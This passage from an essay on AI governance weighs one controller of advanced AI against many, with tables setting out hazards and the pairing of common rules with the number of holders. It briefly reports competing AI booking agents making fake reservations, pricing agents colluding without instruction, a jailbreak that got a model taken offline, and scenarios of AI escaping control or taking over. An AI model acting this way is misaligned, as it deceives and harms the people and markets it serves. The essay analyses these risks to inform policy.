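*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers a smaller version of the same choice. Merging the American projects would end the race between them, but it might lead China to speed up. A single project could spend more on security, but it might provoke bigger attacks sooner. Forethought finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good overall, and tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

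People who worry more about stolen models can reasonably disagree, because with several projects a spy needs to break into only the least secure one. People who think AI is more likely to escape human control than to help someone stage a coup may also accept more concentrated power in return for a slower, more careful project. Forethought would rather work on improving either arrangement than on bringing about a merger.

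### Can rivals keep one another in check?

Rivals have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, which trains its own models, found the jailbreak that led officials to take Fable 5 offline. A government with the only advanced AI would have less reason to look for faults, and it could classify any it found as secret.

With several developers, it is also easier for one to refuse an order, as Anthropic did when it wouldn't let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Managers of a government laboratory would probably have found it much harder to refuse. But the Pentagon could look for another supplier, so one company's refusal protects the public only if other capable developers refuse too.

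Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, show how competing AI systems can each do their job and still produce a bad result. In their example, three AI services compete to reserve restaurant tables in San Francisco. The services learn to make fake bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people end up without dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. The paper attributes this to developers training AI as if the rest of the world never reacted.

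Trivedi and colleagues question whether one well-aligned AI would be safer than many competing ones. They argue that a single system would still have to deal with people and institutions that change their behaviour in response to it. If its alignment were slightly wrong, no other system could compensate.

But they don't think competition leads to cooperation by itself either. Cooperation tends to develop when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and can recognise and punish a cheat before the damage builds up. AI systems often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and they act quickly. In experiments, AI pricing agents have settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude.

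The paper is mainly about how to design AI, so it is only indirect evidence about how many developers the world should have. But it suggests that rivals are a useful check only when institutions can identify and punish bad behaviour.

### The answer depends on the hazard

| Hazard | What reduces the risk | Why | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at one developer | One controller, if the damage could spread worldwide | It can make every developer take the same precautions | If the damage stays local, several developers are safer because the others can carry on |
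| Misuse of a released model | One controller | Otherwise the least careful developer decides what attackers can get | It can't recall weights that are already public |
| War between rivals | One controller, once it is established | Nobody has a rival AI power to fight | An attempt to become the only power could start a war |
| Slow loss of human influence | Neither one nor many reliably | One controller can slow automation but may not need the public, while rivals need people more but can't afford to slow down alone | Rivals could agree to keep people in charge |
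| Tyranny | Many | People can resist with other AI systems or move to another country | Each of several governments could still oppress its own people |

A controller reduces the risk of accidents and misuse only if it is more careful than the developers it controls. A controller that wanted to win a war or an election might release a dangerous model that a cautious company would have held back. People who use AI to protect computer systems also benefit from having more than one source of it. When officials took Fable 5 offline, those users could switch to a rival's model.

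War is the hazard for which the path to a single controller matters most. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that a race between AI powers can end in only four ways:

1. The competitors stop, because they agree to or because someone forces them.
2. One of them wins and prevents the others from continuing.
3. They destroy each other's ability to race.
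4. They all keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Getting close to winning the race is dangerous because the other side may see it coming and try to prevent it. If Beijing believed that an American company was a few weeks away from AI that could disarm China, sabotaging a data centre might look safer than waiting. Washington would face the same temptation if a Chinese company were ahead. *Keep The Future Human* concludes that the race will end either in catastrophic conflict or with AI in charge.

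That conclusion seems too strong. It treats an agreement as almost impossible, although rivals have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Governments may also have only a vague idea of how close a competitor is to winning, and attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous. Still, the argument is a good reason to prefer a controller that both sides create by treaty to one that takes control by winning.

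The risk of tyranny is the clearest reason to keep power dispersed, but dispersed systems can be hard to dismantle. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that governments use for surveillance and military targeting. Highly centralised ones, such as China's IJOP police platform and Russia's Sfera facial recognition system, suit authoritarian rule because few people can veto what they do. The American company Flock Safety runs a more fragmented network of licence-plate cameras, made up of many separate deployments. This makes it hard for any one official to abuse the whole network, but it also means that no single decision can dismantle it.

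### How many hold AI power, and do they follow common rules?

People who argue about whether one actor or many should hold advanced AI often confuse how many actors hold it with whether those actors have to follow common rules.

| | Common rules apply | No common rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| **One holder** | A public project that courts, legislators and foreign inspectors can stop | A ruler with the only advanced AI |
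| **Several holders** | Rival companies that must all pass the same safety tests | An open race |

The companies in Critch's story are in an open race, and the story is much less convincing if every company has to keep people in charge of its decisions. Davidson and his co-authors worry about people who hold AI power without effective checks. Someone can therefore accept both arguments and want several holders of AI power under common rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, because the result depends on whether people can hold the powerful to account and contest their decisions.

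Commercial aviation works roughly this way, without needing a single government or company to own all the planes. Hundreds of airlines compete, but governments agree on minimum safety standards through a UN agency, and national authorities can ground an aircraft.

A controlling actor in AI wouldn't need to own any models either. For example, an international inspectorate could have the power to halt dangerous training at every developer. With no AI of its own, it couldn't use AI to stage a coup, but it could still abuse its position by stopping one company's model and approving a similar one from a company it favoured. Some senators suspected that the June order against Anthropic was biased in this way by a grudge. Published criteria, a right of appeal and inspectors from rival countries would make such abuse harder, but would also slow the inspectorate in an emergency.

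Many AI rules don't have to be universal. The Council on Foreign Relations article that calls fragmentation the new normal also urges readers to embrace it. It predicts that AI governance will emerge where organisations use the technology, such as in banks' credit decisions, drug companies' laboratories and city governments' investment plans. These uses differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all.

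That makes sense for most everyday uses. If one country writes poor rules for credit scoring, its own borrowers suffer most, and other countries can learn from the mistake. But the article is explicitly about AI adoption, and its reasoning doesn't apply to frontier development, where one developer's mistake can harm people everywhere.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests a similar division, in which countries would coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility but otherwise be free to experiment. It argues that complete uniformity is politically impossible, and unwise because countries learn from one another's different approaches.

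The slow loss of human influence is hard to place in this division. It would come mostly from ordinary uses of AI in offices and ministries, which countries could otherwise regulate as they liked. But a country that insisted that people make decisions might fall behind one that didn't, so it might need its rivals to commit to the same. Governments would have to agree on which decisions people must continue to make, because common rules about dangerous training runs wouldn't help. So far the United States and China have discussed this mainly for military operations and nuclear weapons.
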